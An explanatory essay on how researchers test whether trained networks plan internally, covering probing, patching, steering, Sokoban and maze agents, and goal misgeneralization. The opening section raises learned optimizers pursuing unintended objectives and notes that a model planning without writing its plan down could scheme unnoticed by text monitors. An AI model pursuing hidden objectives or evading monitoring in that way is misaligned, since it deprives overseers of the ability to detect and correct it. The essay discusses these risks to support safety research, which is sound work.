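# Evidence of planning and search inside trained neural networks, and whether their absence could be shown

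## What internal planning means and how researchers look for it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network's outputs score well on some task, and nobody writes the rules the finished network follows. Such networks play strong chess, solve puzzles in which one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and complete rhyming couplets. People do these things partly by thinking ahead, and internal planning is the corresponding process in a network. The network forms a sequence of future actions within its own computation, evaluates the sequence by its predicted consequences, and acts on the result.

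Internal planning excludes the search programs that humans wrote around the networks in many chess engines, and the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. The open question is what the network does by itself, for example whether it considers later moves or matches a pattern when it produces a strong chess move in a single run. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. A player can find a fork by working out the next few moves, or can recognise its geometry and play it because forks are usually good. The second method is a heuristic, a learned rule that maps features of the present situation to an action without working out future steps. A network with enough heuristics might play very well.

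Whether a network plans or relies on heuristics matters for predicting what it will do in situations unlike its training. Heuristics fail when the features they depend on no longer accompany good outcomes. A network that works out consequences afresh should stay competent for longer, which is a worry if it is pursuing an unintended objective. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what happens if training produces a network that searches for options scoring well on some internal objective. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer. Training selects for good scores, which more than one objective can produce. In their example, an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have acquired the objective "reach doors" or "reach red things", and nobody can tell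 which until it meets a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

An agent using a crude heuristic of turning towards red would make the same mistake in that maze, so the mistake alone is not evidence of search. Search would make the mistake more serious, because the agent could find its way to the wrong thing even in mazes that no heuristic had prepared it for. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out a further concern for language models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, which is that a model that plans without writing the plan down could scheme unnoticed by the people or programs that monitor its text.

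### One run of a network

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. The input enters as a list of numbers. Each layer uses its weights to turn the list into a new one for the next layer, and the last layer produces the output, such as a score for every legal chess move or every possible next word. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. A trained network's weights stay the same from run to run, but its activations depend on the input, so if the network has a plan for a particular chess position, that plan must be in the activations.

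Most of the networks in this field are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer divides its input into positions. In a language model each position holds a token, which is a word or a piece of one; in the chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied, each holds one of the 64 squares. Every position has its own vector of activations, and each layer adds to that vector:

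new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. Each position computes a "query" and a "key", both short vectors, and the match between one position's query and another's key determines how much information flows from the second to the first. A unit that does this is called an attention head, and a layer runs many heads side by side. In a language model, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, but in the chess network it flows between any two squares. Researchers can therefore look for information flowing from the square of a later move to the square of an earlier one.

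A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so any planning within one forward pass has to finish in that many steps. Recurrent networks can plan for longer because they apply the same layers repeatedly and carry activations over from one move in a game to the next. A plan can therefore persist and improve during the game.

### Five tools and one small maze

One invented example will illustrate all the tools. A network steers a cart through a maze. The cart first turns left or right. Whichever way it turns, it reaches a second junction, where it turns up or down and enters one of four rooms. Each room holds between 0 and 9 coins, and the network receives all four numbers at the start. It produces each turn in a separate forward pass. On the map used below, the left rooms hold 6 coins (up) and 5 (down), and the right rooms hold 9 (up) and 0 (down).

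The best route is right, then up. A network could miss this route and still do well overall. For example, it could add up the coins on each side and turn towards the larger total. On this map that rule chooses left, where there are 11 coins against 9 on the right. With random coin counts, the totals rule turns towards a room with the most coins on about 89% of maps. The invented network turns right on the map above, so it does not follow the totals rule. We still need to find out whether the second turn, up, has anything to do with its choice of the first.

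A **probe** is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. Here they would collect several thousand maps on which the cart turns right, save the activations from the first pass, and label each record with the second turn that followed. A linear probe scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the activations and picks the answer with the higher score. If the probe is correct 95% of the time, that shows only that the first pass contains information about the second turn in an accessible form. Later layers may not use it.

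The network may not have computed which number is larger. The coin counts are in the input, and a weighted sum of the raw input can determine whether the upper number is larger than the lower, so in a maze this small a probe on the raw map would do just as well. This comparison is more informative on harder tasks, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same probes on the raw input as a baseline. Jenner and colleagues trained theirs on a copy of the network with random weights. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend another control, which is to give the probe random labels and see how well it does on those, since any success there comes from the probe's own capacity. If a probe fails, the network may still hold the information in a form that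 a weighted sum cannot extract.

**Activation patching.** Probes only observe. Activation patching intervenes, by replacing an activation with the one from a different input. Researchers run the network on a "corrupted" map and save one activation, then run it on the original map, overwrite the matching activation with the saved one, and let the pass continue. The effect is

effect = M(original run) − M(patched run)

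where M measures the output, often as the log odds of the correct move.

Patching can test only for what differs between the two inputs, so the choice of corrupted map decides what the test can show. Suppose the right-hand rooms change from 9 and 0 to 5 and 4. The best first turn is now left, since 6 beats 5, but the total on the right is still 9, so the totals rule gives the same answer as before. If patching an activation from this map flips the cart from right to left, the activation carried something other than the total that the network needed. Jenner and colleagues chose their corrupted chess positions on the same principle, generating many small changes to a position and keeping those that altered the strong network's preferred move while hardly affecting a weaker network. Even so, the flip in the maze would not show that the second turn matters, because the better turn on the right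 is up on both maps.

**Ablation** removes a component's contribution, usually by setting its output to zero. Suppose the probe found the second turn in the output of one attention head, and setting that output to zero makes the cart's first turns little better than chance. The head is then necessary for the network's performance on these maps, but it may not be sufficient, and the result does not show what the head computes. Ablating almost any component can hurt performance, so researchers also ablate random components of the same size for comparison. A narrower variant removes only the direction that the probe uses. If h is the activation vector and w is the probe's weight vector, the edited vector is h − (h·w / w·w)w. If performance survives an ablation, the network may still have been using the component, since networks often do the same job in several places.

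In **steering**, researchers add a vector to the activations to push behaviour in a chosen direction, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. The vector v can be the probe's weights or the difference between the average activations in two kinds of case. In the maze, they might add the vector for "down at the right-hand junction" in both passes. If the cart still turns right and then goes down into the empty room, the representation controls the second turn but does not affect the first. Going down on the right leads to no coins, so if the cart turns left instead, the first turn depends on what the second would lead to.

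If adding a steering vector changes a network's behaviour in a way that adding a random vector of the same length does not, that is good evidence that the steering vector's direction can influence behaviour. It is weaker evidence about how the network normally works. Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector can affect several features at once, or act through a route that ordinary inputs never use.

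A **feature circuit** is a graph of interpretable internal features and their causal effects on one another and on the output. Single activations often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train an auxiliary network, a transcoder, that imitates an MLP while keeping only a few of its own units active at a time. They label each unit, or feature, from the inputs that activate it most, then calculate how strongly each active feature raises the others. For the maze, the circuit might run from "9 coins, upper right" to "up at the right-hand junction" to "9 coins ahead" to "turn right".

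This is the only one of the five tools that gives a possible route from input to output, and researchers can then test each link with ablation and steering. But each graph describes a single input. The transcoder only approximates the original computation, people choose the labels, and the version that Hanna and Ameisen use takes the attention pattern as given, so it doesn't explain why information flowed where it did. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

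### A ladder of definitions

Even with perfect tools, researchers would still disagree about what counts as planning. They have used the word to mean quite different things, and it helps to order these meanings roughly from weak to strong.

The weakest evidence of planning is that a future step is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict a later action or word from the model's current activations. Hanna and Ameisen criticize earlier work on language models for often stopping here. They give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its outputs far in advance, but nobody would say that the model plans them.

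Look-ahead is more demanding, because the network must represent a future step and use it to choose the present one, even if it follows only a single line of play. Evidence for look-ahead must therefore include an intervention. Search also requires the network to generate several possible futures, compare them and use the comparison to choose. Jenner and colleagues state that they tested for look-ahead along one line and did not test whether their network compares lines.

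Bush and colleagues needed a definition of planning that could apply to a model-free agent, meaning one trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) without being given a model of its environment or a planning procedure. The usual definition in reinforcement learning would have excluded their agent because it requires an explicit world model, a component that predicts what each action will lead to. So they set three conditions: the agent must form plans (sequences of potential future actions), it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, by whatever method, and the plans must influence what it does. Neighbouring fields use the term similarly. Classical AI treats planning as a search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and neuroscientists have defined it as the selection of actions by the desirability of their outcomes. An agent that meets the three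 conditions is doing internal planning in the sense given at the start.

Hubinger and colleagues set the most demanding test. They define a system as an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". They stress that this depends on internal structure, not behaviour, so a network that acts as if it had a goal without explicitly representing one does not qualify. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle very reliably but does not optimize for anything; its designer did the optimizing.

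That word also causes trouble. Hubinger and colleagues treat human brains as optimizers that evolution produced, yet presumably no part of the brain holds an explicit objective function that the rest maximizes. They also leave open whether search is necessary, or sufficient, for a system to pursue a coherent objective. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger said that optimization is notoriously hard to define and that his own paper's definition is a very mechanistic one. He also mentioned rival accounts, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, on which a system has goals if treating it as having them predicts its behaviour well.

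The ladder's order is only approximate. An agent that forms one plan, finds a fault in it and repairs it can meet Bush and colleagues' definition without ever comparing two complete plans. An optimizer in Hubinger's sense might search over single outputs rather than sequences of actions. The order is still a useful rough guide to how much evidence a claim needs.

Language models need their own definition of planning, because their actions are words and a planned word may lie several words ahead. Hanna and Ameisen set two causal conditions. The first, forward planning, requires the model to hold an early representation that causes a specific word to appear later than the next position. The second, backward planning, requires the same representation to make the model choose the words in between so that they lead up to the planned one. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent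 "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas". If removing that representation prevents "Austin" from appearing, the model has planned forward but not backward, because "is" would come next whatever the capital. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the model has to produce "a" or "an" before the noun, and the noun determines which is correct. If a representation of "accountant" causes the model to produce "an" and then "accountant", both conditions hold.

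On the ladder, forward planning alone ranks below look-ahead, because the future word doesn't have to affect the present one. Backward planning is a form of look-ahead. A model can meet both conditions without comparing "accountant" with "bookkeeper" or scoring either against an objective.

### What can pass for planning

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) lists the main ways to make good choices about the future without planning at the moment of decision. Heuristics are the most familiar. Stored policies are similar, and link a situation directly to an action. For example, a network trained many times on the map above could have memorized "on this map, turn right".

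Stored values are a little more flexible. The network has learned how well things tend to turn out after each action, and it picks the action with the highest value. If a right turn on this map has usually led to 9 coins, the stored value of "right" is about 9. The network doesn't compute any future steps when it chooses. The weakness is that if somebody empties the upper right room, the stored value stays at 9 until further training corrects it.

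The hardest rival to exclude is the successor representation. It stores, for each situation or action, a prediction of which states will follow and how often. The value of an option is then a sum over those states:

value of option = Σ (expected visits to state × reward in that state)

Suppose that on past trips the cart went up at the second junction 70% of the time, whichever way it had turned at the first. The left turn scores 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 = 5.7 and the right turn scores 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 0 = 6.3, so the cart correctly turns right. It also adapts when the coins change. On the corrupted map, with coins of 5 and 4 on the right, the right turn scores 4.7 and the cart turns left. This network would therefore pass the behavioural check that exposed the totals rule, without ever working out what the cart will do at the second junction this time.

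Swapping the 9 and the 0 is one way to expose it. A planner still turns right and then goes down, but the stored frequencies now give the right side a value of 0.3 × 9 = 2.7, so the cart turns left. The boundary is not sharp, though. If the stored prediction depended on the coin counts, so that it was "up" only when the upper room had more coins, it would amount to look-ahead.

Sion argues that content about the future, the computation that constructs it, and its influence on the choice are separate matters, and that evidence for one does not establish the others. Probes provide evidence about the content, while patching, ablation and steering provide evidence about its influence. To show that a network constructs a future step during the decision, rather than retrieving a stored prediction, researchers have to follow the computation itself, which is the most laborious part of the work. Networks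 can also mix different methods of choosing. Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose difficult chess positions and do not claim that their network looks ahead in every position.

### One network, several verdicts

Suppose somebody works out exactly what the cart network does. In the first pass, it finds the better second turn on the right, looks up how many coins are there, and turns right if there are at least 7. Otherwise it turns left. It examines the rooms on the left only after the cart gets there.

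This network would produce every result imagined above. A probe would find the second turn because the researchers used only maps on which the cart goes right. On the corrupted map, the best room on the right has 5 coins instead of 9, which is below the threshold, so the cart turns left. Steering towards "down" lowers the expected coins to 0, which also makes the cart turn left. The only clue was that the feature circuit contained no node for the left-hand rooms.

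| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A future step is decodable | Yes, when the cart goes right | The first pass computes the turn at the right-hand junction |
| Look-ahead | Yes | A change to that second turn changes the first |
| Search | No | The network never represents a future on the left |
| Plans formed, evaluated and acted on | Arguably yes | It forms "right, then up", checks the coins there, and acts on the check |
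| Search against an explicit objective | No | It accepts the first good enough option and never looks for the best |

The fourth verdict is open to dispute, because reading a number off the map may be too little to count as predicting a consequence, and the three conditions don't set a minimum. Because the cart doesn't search, it sometimes makes the wrong first turn. When there are 9 coins on the left and the best it can get on the right is 8, it turns right and ends up with one coin fewer. On random maps its first turn is correct about 82% of the time, compared with 89% for the totals rule. In this maze, a heuristic with no look-ahead therefore outscores a network that looks ahead, so ranking the two by score alone would mislead anyone trying to find the planner.

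## What behaviour can show before the network is opened

In a maze with two junctions, a heuristic can outscore a network that looks ahead. Harder puzzles should leave less room for heuristics, and a common choice is Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and if the corner is not a target, the level becomes unsolvable. Boxes can also block one another. A push that looks like progress may therefore make the level unsolvable long before this is apparent.

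In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a model-free agent to play Sokoban on computer-generated levels, each with four boxes on a 10 × 10 grid. The agent earned points for placing boxes and for finishing the level, and lost a small amount with every step.

They called their design the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. A ConvLSTM is a recurrent layer whose memory has the shape of the board. It keeps a vector of 32 numbers for every square and updates each vector from the neighbouring squares, using the same weights everywhere. The main version, DRC(3,3), stacks three of these layers and runs the stack three times before each move. If s is the content of the memory, x the current board and f one run of the stack, then

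new s = f(f(f(old s, x), x), x)

This gives the agent nine successive layers of computation for each move, and the memory carries over from one move to the next.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects, because definitions that require an explicit world model would have excluded their agent. They asked whether a definition should exclude a deep network that had learned to imitate a planning program almost perfectly, just because of how it works inside. They then listed three things a planner should be able to do and tested for those. The tests can be run without opening the network, but passing them doesn't establish internal planning in the sense used here. A perfect imitator would pass on familiar levels however it worked, and might differ from a planner only on unfamiliar ones.

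### Three tests of a Sokoban agent

Guez and colleagues expected a planner to cope with new situations. After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of levels that it had never seen. A network that simulates possible futures solved 84%, and one structured like a search tree solved 57%, though the structure of both mirrored a planning algorithm. DRC(3,3) also coped with more boxes than it had trained on. Its performance fell by 3.5% when the number of boxes rose from four to seven, compared with 18.5% for DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs it once per move.

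These results make memorization unlikely, but they are weak evidence of planning. A ResNet, a deep network with no memory between moves, solved 96% of the same levels. Either the ResNet planned too, or most of the levels didn't require planning. The extra boxes may also be a smaller change than they seem. The DRC applies the same weights at every square, so a rule about a box beside a wall works for any number of boxes. Strong chess play without an external search program is ambiguous in the same way.

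Guez and colleagues also expected a planner to learn from little data, because learning how boxes move should take fewer examples than learning the best move in every position. They cut the training set from 900,000 levels to 10,000 and compared each network's success on training levels with its success on new ones. The gap was 6.5 percentage points for DRC(3,3) and 33.5 for the smaller DRC(1,1), although a larger network might be expected to memorize more. DRC(3,3) has more weights and does about three times as much computation per move, so the comparison can't show whether it generalized better because it learned a better algorithm or because it is a more capable network. When Guez and colleagues trained both networks to copy an expert's moves instead, the larger one again generalized better.

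The test that later researchers adopted most gave the agent extra thinking time. At the start of a level, Guez and colleagues replaced the trained agent's moves with up to ten "no-ops", actions that do nothing. The board stayed the same, so the network got more runs of f but no new information. Its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory was a flat list instead of a grid, did not improve, so recurrence alone doesn't produce the effect.

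The medium set contains levels that a DRC(1,1) failed ten times when Guez and colleagues reset its memory before every move. The gain therefore appeared on levels that a network had failed when it could not continue a computation from one move to the next.

### Pacing before the first push

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained the agent again and found a similar gain. Six extra steps raised the success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, and the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps.

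On levels that the agent solved only with the six extra steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. In one of these levels, it moved a box slightly, then cut off a second box from its target while trying to place a third. With the extra steps, it placed the boxes in an order that left room for all of them. The extra time did not always help, and in another level it led the agent to take a longer route with needless backtracking.

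The stranger finding was that the agent already made time for itself. It often walked in a circle and returned to its starting square without touching a box. Every step cost 0.1 points, so circling was a pure loss unless the time was worth something. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, most of which began within the first five steps. They then intervened in three ways:

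- They forced six no-ops at the start of each level, and about 75% of the early cycles disappeared.
- They waited until the agent was about to begin a cycle and substituted the same number of no-ops. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps, which is the median length of a solution on the standard levels.
- They retrained the agent with a no-op action that cost less than moving. No-ops replaced many of the circling steps, while the total number of steps spent stalling stayed roughly constant.

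This is good evidence that most of the circling serves to gain computing time, although some cycles are probably accidental. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) distinguishes learning how to think from learning when to think, and argues that an agent with a fixed amount of computation per step learns only how. Circling blurs that distinction because the DRC, which can't change how many times it runs its layers before a move, can get more runs by making extra moves.

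If the agent used its thinking time to run something like a textbook search, levels that need more searching should also need more thinking steps. Taufeeque and colleagues compared the agent with A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising positions first. The number of positions A* had to explore did not predict how many thinking steps the agent needed. The agent could still be searching with a different estimate of which positions are promising.

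### What else improves with repetition

Algorithms that don't plan can also gain from extra time, which Guez and colleagues treated as an essential property of a planning algorithm. One example is a rule for mazes that marks any square, other than the start and the goal, with walls or marked squares on at least three of its four sides. The first pass marks only the last square of each dead end, the next pass marks the square before it, and a dead end six squares long takes six passes to fill. A walker that avoids marked squares will take fewer wrong turns if it waits for more passes before setting off. Even walking in circles first may help, because it allows time for more passes. Yet the rule uses only a square and its neighbours, and never forms or evaluates a sequence of moves.

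Bush and colleagues asked whether the DRC's behaviour might come from complex learned heuristics rather than planning. Running the same layers more times could simply act like a deeper network that recognizes more complicated patterns on the board. To answer this, they had to decode plans from the agent's activations, as Taufeeque and colleagues also did.

Networks that solve Sudoku show how hard it is to infer a mechanism from improvement over repeated runs. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small recurrent network that produces a complete grid and revises it with each run. The task involves no sequence of actions in a changing environment and no irreversible moves, yet the average error still falls smoothly as the runs accumulate, as one would expect if each run improved the answer a little. On a single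 puzzle, however, the error typically drops at first, stays flat for many runs, and then either falls suddenly to zero or never reaches it.

Ren and Liu call this guessing. In their account, the network settles on the first stable answer it finds, right or wrong, and may get stuck there. On some puzzles with only one row to fill, the network found the correct answer within two runs, but further runs changed it to a wrong one.

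Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, describe the same kind of network as gradually refining a solution. Recurrent networks improved over 16 steps, while a single-pass transformer did not. Copying the network's internal state from a late step into an earlier one raised accuracy slightly. But these results don't rule out sudden jumps on single puzzles, because they are averages over many puzzles, and Ren and Liu's averages were smooth too. The Sokoban gain of 4.7% is also an average, so anyone who runs the thinking-time test should look at individual levels before deciding what kind of process produced the gain.

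### Planners that gain nothing from waiting

A network may have a plan even if extra time doesn't improve its performance. A network with a fixed number of layers and no memory computes the same activations whenever it receives the same input. The invented cart network looked ahead, yet it would make the same turn each time it was shown the same map.

Taufeeque and colleagues' ResNet illustrates the difficulty. It solved 98% of the standard Sokoban levels and 59% of the medium ones, while the DRC solved 77% of the medium levels. The ResNet has no memory, so it could not use thinking steps or benefit from pacing. Yet a probe predicted its future box movements about as well as the DRC's. This is evidence only that its future steps can be decoded, but it shows that the thinking-time test can miss something worth investigating.

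Even a recurrent planner may gain nothing from extra thinking time if it finishes its plan before the first move. The gain can also shrink as an agent improves. In the DRC, most of the gain appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. It later stopped growing on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones, although the agent kept solving more of them. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the agent had learned better heuristics for when to think. On medium levels, the finished agent would therefore show a smaller effect than an earlier version, which might lead a researcher to the wrong conclusion about which version planned more.

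### Foraging in a larger world

In Sokoban, the player sees the whole board and every level has a definite end. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, built a more open-ended environment called ForageWorld. The agent has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators to stay alive in a 96 × 96 arena, but it sees only the 9 × 11 squares around it. Its food is cows, found in patches that run out and slowly refill. Whenever the agent dies, it starts again in a new arena.

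Trained recurrent agents began each life by looping out from the starting point and back, in a new direction each time, until they had covered most of the arena. After that they mostly walked directly between food patches they had already found. They were rewarded only for keeping up health, food, water and energy, not for exploring.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the agents' choices of patch, using the situation 50 steps before each meal. Agents preferred patches they had visited recently, where they had seen more cows and met fewer predators. An agent that planned its meals might well choose this way, but so might one that relied on a stored value for each patch.

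Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) accept that implicit planning is very difficult to identify "using behavior alone". An agent walking towards food might be following a planned route, deciding step by step from memory, or obeying a simple rule. As further evidence, they cite a decoder that predicted the agent's position 50–100 steps ahead from its recurrent state.

That evidence shows only that a future position is decodable, because no intervention tested whether the agent used the information. The result also depended on an added training objective that rewarded the network for predicting its current position. When the researchers removed it, the decoder did no better than chance. Agents trained without the objective did worse in large arenas, but the 2025 paper reports little effect on how they moved. The 2026 article instead credits the objective with inducing complex, animal-like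 behaviour. If the 2025 paper is right, either the planning-like movement didn't depend on the decoded information or these agents still had it in a form the decoder missed, and watching them forage can't show which.

### A checklist of behavioural signs

| Sign | How it can appear without planning | How a planner can lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Solves new or larger problems | Local rules carry over to them | Its predictions fail outside the training conditions |
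| Learns from few examples | The network's design happens to suit the task | Learning to plan takes many examples |
| Improves with extra time | Repeated heuristics or guesses improve the answer | It has a fixed depth, or finishes its plan before the first move |
| Stalls before an irreversible move | It circles by accident, or uses the time for something else | It has no memory in which to continue the computation, or stalling costs too much |
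| Chooses sensibly among remembered places | Stored values rank the places | It plans well for an objective that the researchers did not measure |

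## Finding and moving a goal inside a maze-solving network

An agent that plans needs a goal, and a goal may be easier to find inside a network than a plan because it can be as simple as one place on a map. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for a goal in a network that steers a mouse through mazes to find cheese, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). To their knowledge, nobody had previously located a goal inside a network trained to act.

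Another group, Langosco and colleagues, had trained the network by reinforcement learning. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every place in an image. The network receives a picture of the whole maze and outputs a probability for each of five actions: moving up, down, left or right, or staying put. It has no memory, so any planning has to happen within the single forward pass that produces each move.

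During training, the mouse started at the bottom left and the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. The mouse could therefore get most of the way to its reward by heading for the top right, whether or not it looked for cheese. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Hubinger proposed this kind of task in 2019. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere after training, the mouse sometimes ignored it and walked competently to the top right. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a network keeps its skills outside training but pursues an unintended objective.

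### Cheese or corner

These mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares. The routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner usually share a stretch and then split at a square Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They ran the network in 10,000 random mazes and discarded those where the routes never split or where the cheese lay in its familiar region. In the remaining 5,239 runs, the mouse reached the cheese about 71% of the time.

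They then fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese, using three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these was longer. Together they predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that the mouse reaches the cheese.

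Mini and colleagues infer that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. The part about context seems right, because features of the maze could not predict the choice if it were random. Whether the network has several goals is partly a matter of description, since a single rule that compares a pull towards the cheese with a pull towards the corner, and follows the stronger, would produce much the same behaviour. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, a 2023 blog post in which Turner, Grietzer and colleagues first described the work, also reports that cheese and corner do not explain all of the mouse's behaviour, since in some mazes it goes to neither.

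I put less weight on the third distance, the straight line from the decision square to the cheese. Only the number of steps should matter to an ideal agent, so Mini and colleagues take the effect of straight-line distance as a sign that cheese attracts the mouse more when it looks close. But the two distances from the decision square are strongly correlated (0.886), and dropping the straight-line one lowers the accuracy only to 81.7%. In four of the 13 networks they compared, each trained with a different size of cheese region, the effect of straight-line distance vanished or reversed. The effect of the distance from cheese to corner persisted in all 13.

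Better evidence that agents can have consistent preferences outside their training comes from Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given shape and colour in a maze. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. Brown and Young offered every agent pairs of objects, including some with unfamiliar shapes and colours, and gave each object a score s such that

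probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Training had not required this consistency. Features of the first object also kept some of their appeal after training on the second. The mouse may have kept an earlier goal in a similar way. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a follow-up post from July 2023, includes a self-described "wild guess" that the network first learned to go to the corner and never fully unlearned it.

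### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Mini and colleagues then examined a layer about halfway through the network. Its activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid laid over the maze, or 32,768 numbers in all. When they moved the cheese, the positive values in channel 55 moved with it. They picked out 11 such channels by eye.

To test whether the network uses these channels, the researchers used a form of activation patching, replacing the 11 channels' values with those from a second maze that had different walls. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, this should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When it is in a different place, the mouse should act as if the cheese had moved. Across 200 mazes, the most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was elsewhere in the second maze and in 11% when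 it was in the same place.

The same turn is often right for both cheese locations, so the 40% doesn't mean that the channels failed in the other 60% of cases. A fairer benchmark would be how often moving the real cheese changes the action. The 11% is more troubling because it means the channels also carry something other than the cheese's location.

A second measurement points the same way. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes:

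| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese placed at random |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that follow the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The location of the cheese matters only for the first of the two groups of channels, and most of that group's effect remains even when the location stays the same. Mini and colleagues concede that these results are somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels carried only the location. They also note that the average could reflect either many trivial changes or a few decisive ones.

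### Moving the goal by hand

Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze. The mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked best for targets near the route from the start to the top right. In a comment on the blog post, a team member guessed that in the largest mazes, editing about 11 activations would send the mouse to the top left about 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time.

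To measure the effect more carefully, they removed the cheese, targeted each open square in turn and calculated

path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the network gives to the correct moves along the direct route to the target. On 13 × 13 mazes the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These are averages per step, not success rates. If every step of a ten-step route had a probability of 0.695, the mouse would walk the whole route without a wrong move only 2.6% of the time, compared with 1.3% at 0.647. It could still arrive after a detour.

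Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other circuits for following cheese, which they did not find. That is likely, since they chose the channels by eye in one layer. But part of the shortfall may come from the edits themselves, because one positive number per channel is a crude copy of the pattern that real cheese produces. Transplanting the full pattern in all 11 channels from a maze with cheese on the target square would separate the two explanations. If that also worked less well than moving the cheese, other circuits would have to be responsible. Missing some circuits does little to weaken the claim that these channels influence the mouse, but it is a serious obstacle to showing that a network contains no planning.

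### A belief about cheese or a desire for it

A reader of the blog post asked why channel 55 should count as part of the network's motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode where the cheese is. One of the team replied that any motivation must ultimately consist of operations that don't look like motivation, and that changing the network's representation of the cheese's location is one way to redirect its search. Another reply was that different channels seem to start slightly different computations, each favouring the cheese under its own conditions.

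I think the reader's description fits channel 55 better, because the channel can mark the cheese in mazes where the mouse ignores it and heads for the corner. Another experiment by Mini and colleagues supports this view. They computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations without cheese from its activations with cheese. Subtracting this vector during a run made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. This makes sense if the vector controls whether the network detects cheese, because cheese that is already visible can't become much more visible. A vector that controlled how strongly the network pursues cheese should have worked in both directions. The cheese vector worked in other mazes only when their cheese was within about two squares of the original position.

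Channel 55 therefore represents a goal in a limited sense. When the mouse is going for the cheese, the channel encodes its destination, and editing the channel changes where the mouse goes. But the mouse's choice of the cheese over the corner must depend at least partly on something other than this channel.

### Why a movable goal is not a plan

Suppose a mouse always steps onto the adjacent open square closest to the cheese in a straight line. Its network would need to represent the cheese's location, and editing that representation would redirect the mouse. But the mouse would choose only its next step, without planning a route. Redirecting an agent this way therefore shows that it uses the destination, but not whether it plans or only reacts.

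The compass rule gets stuck in dead ends, and some language models fail in a similar way. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave mazes to four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and told them where the target was. When the prompt did not ask for reasoning, the models tended to head straight towards the target and get lost. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved almost none of the 5 × 5 mazes with that prompt, but solved 78% when told to reason step by step first.

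The mouse does better than this, so its network must use the walls somehow. Mini and colleagues compared one pair of mazes that had the same two straight-line distances but a longer walk to the cheese in one. The mouse was far less likely to go for the cheese in the maze with the longer walk. We would expect this if the network worked out the route, but it could also have learned that certain arrangements of walls usually make cheese hard to reach. Or it could fill in dead ends, as one recurrent maze-solving network does.

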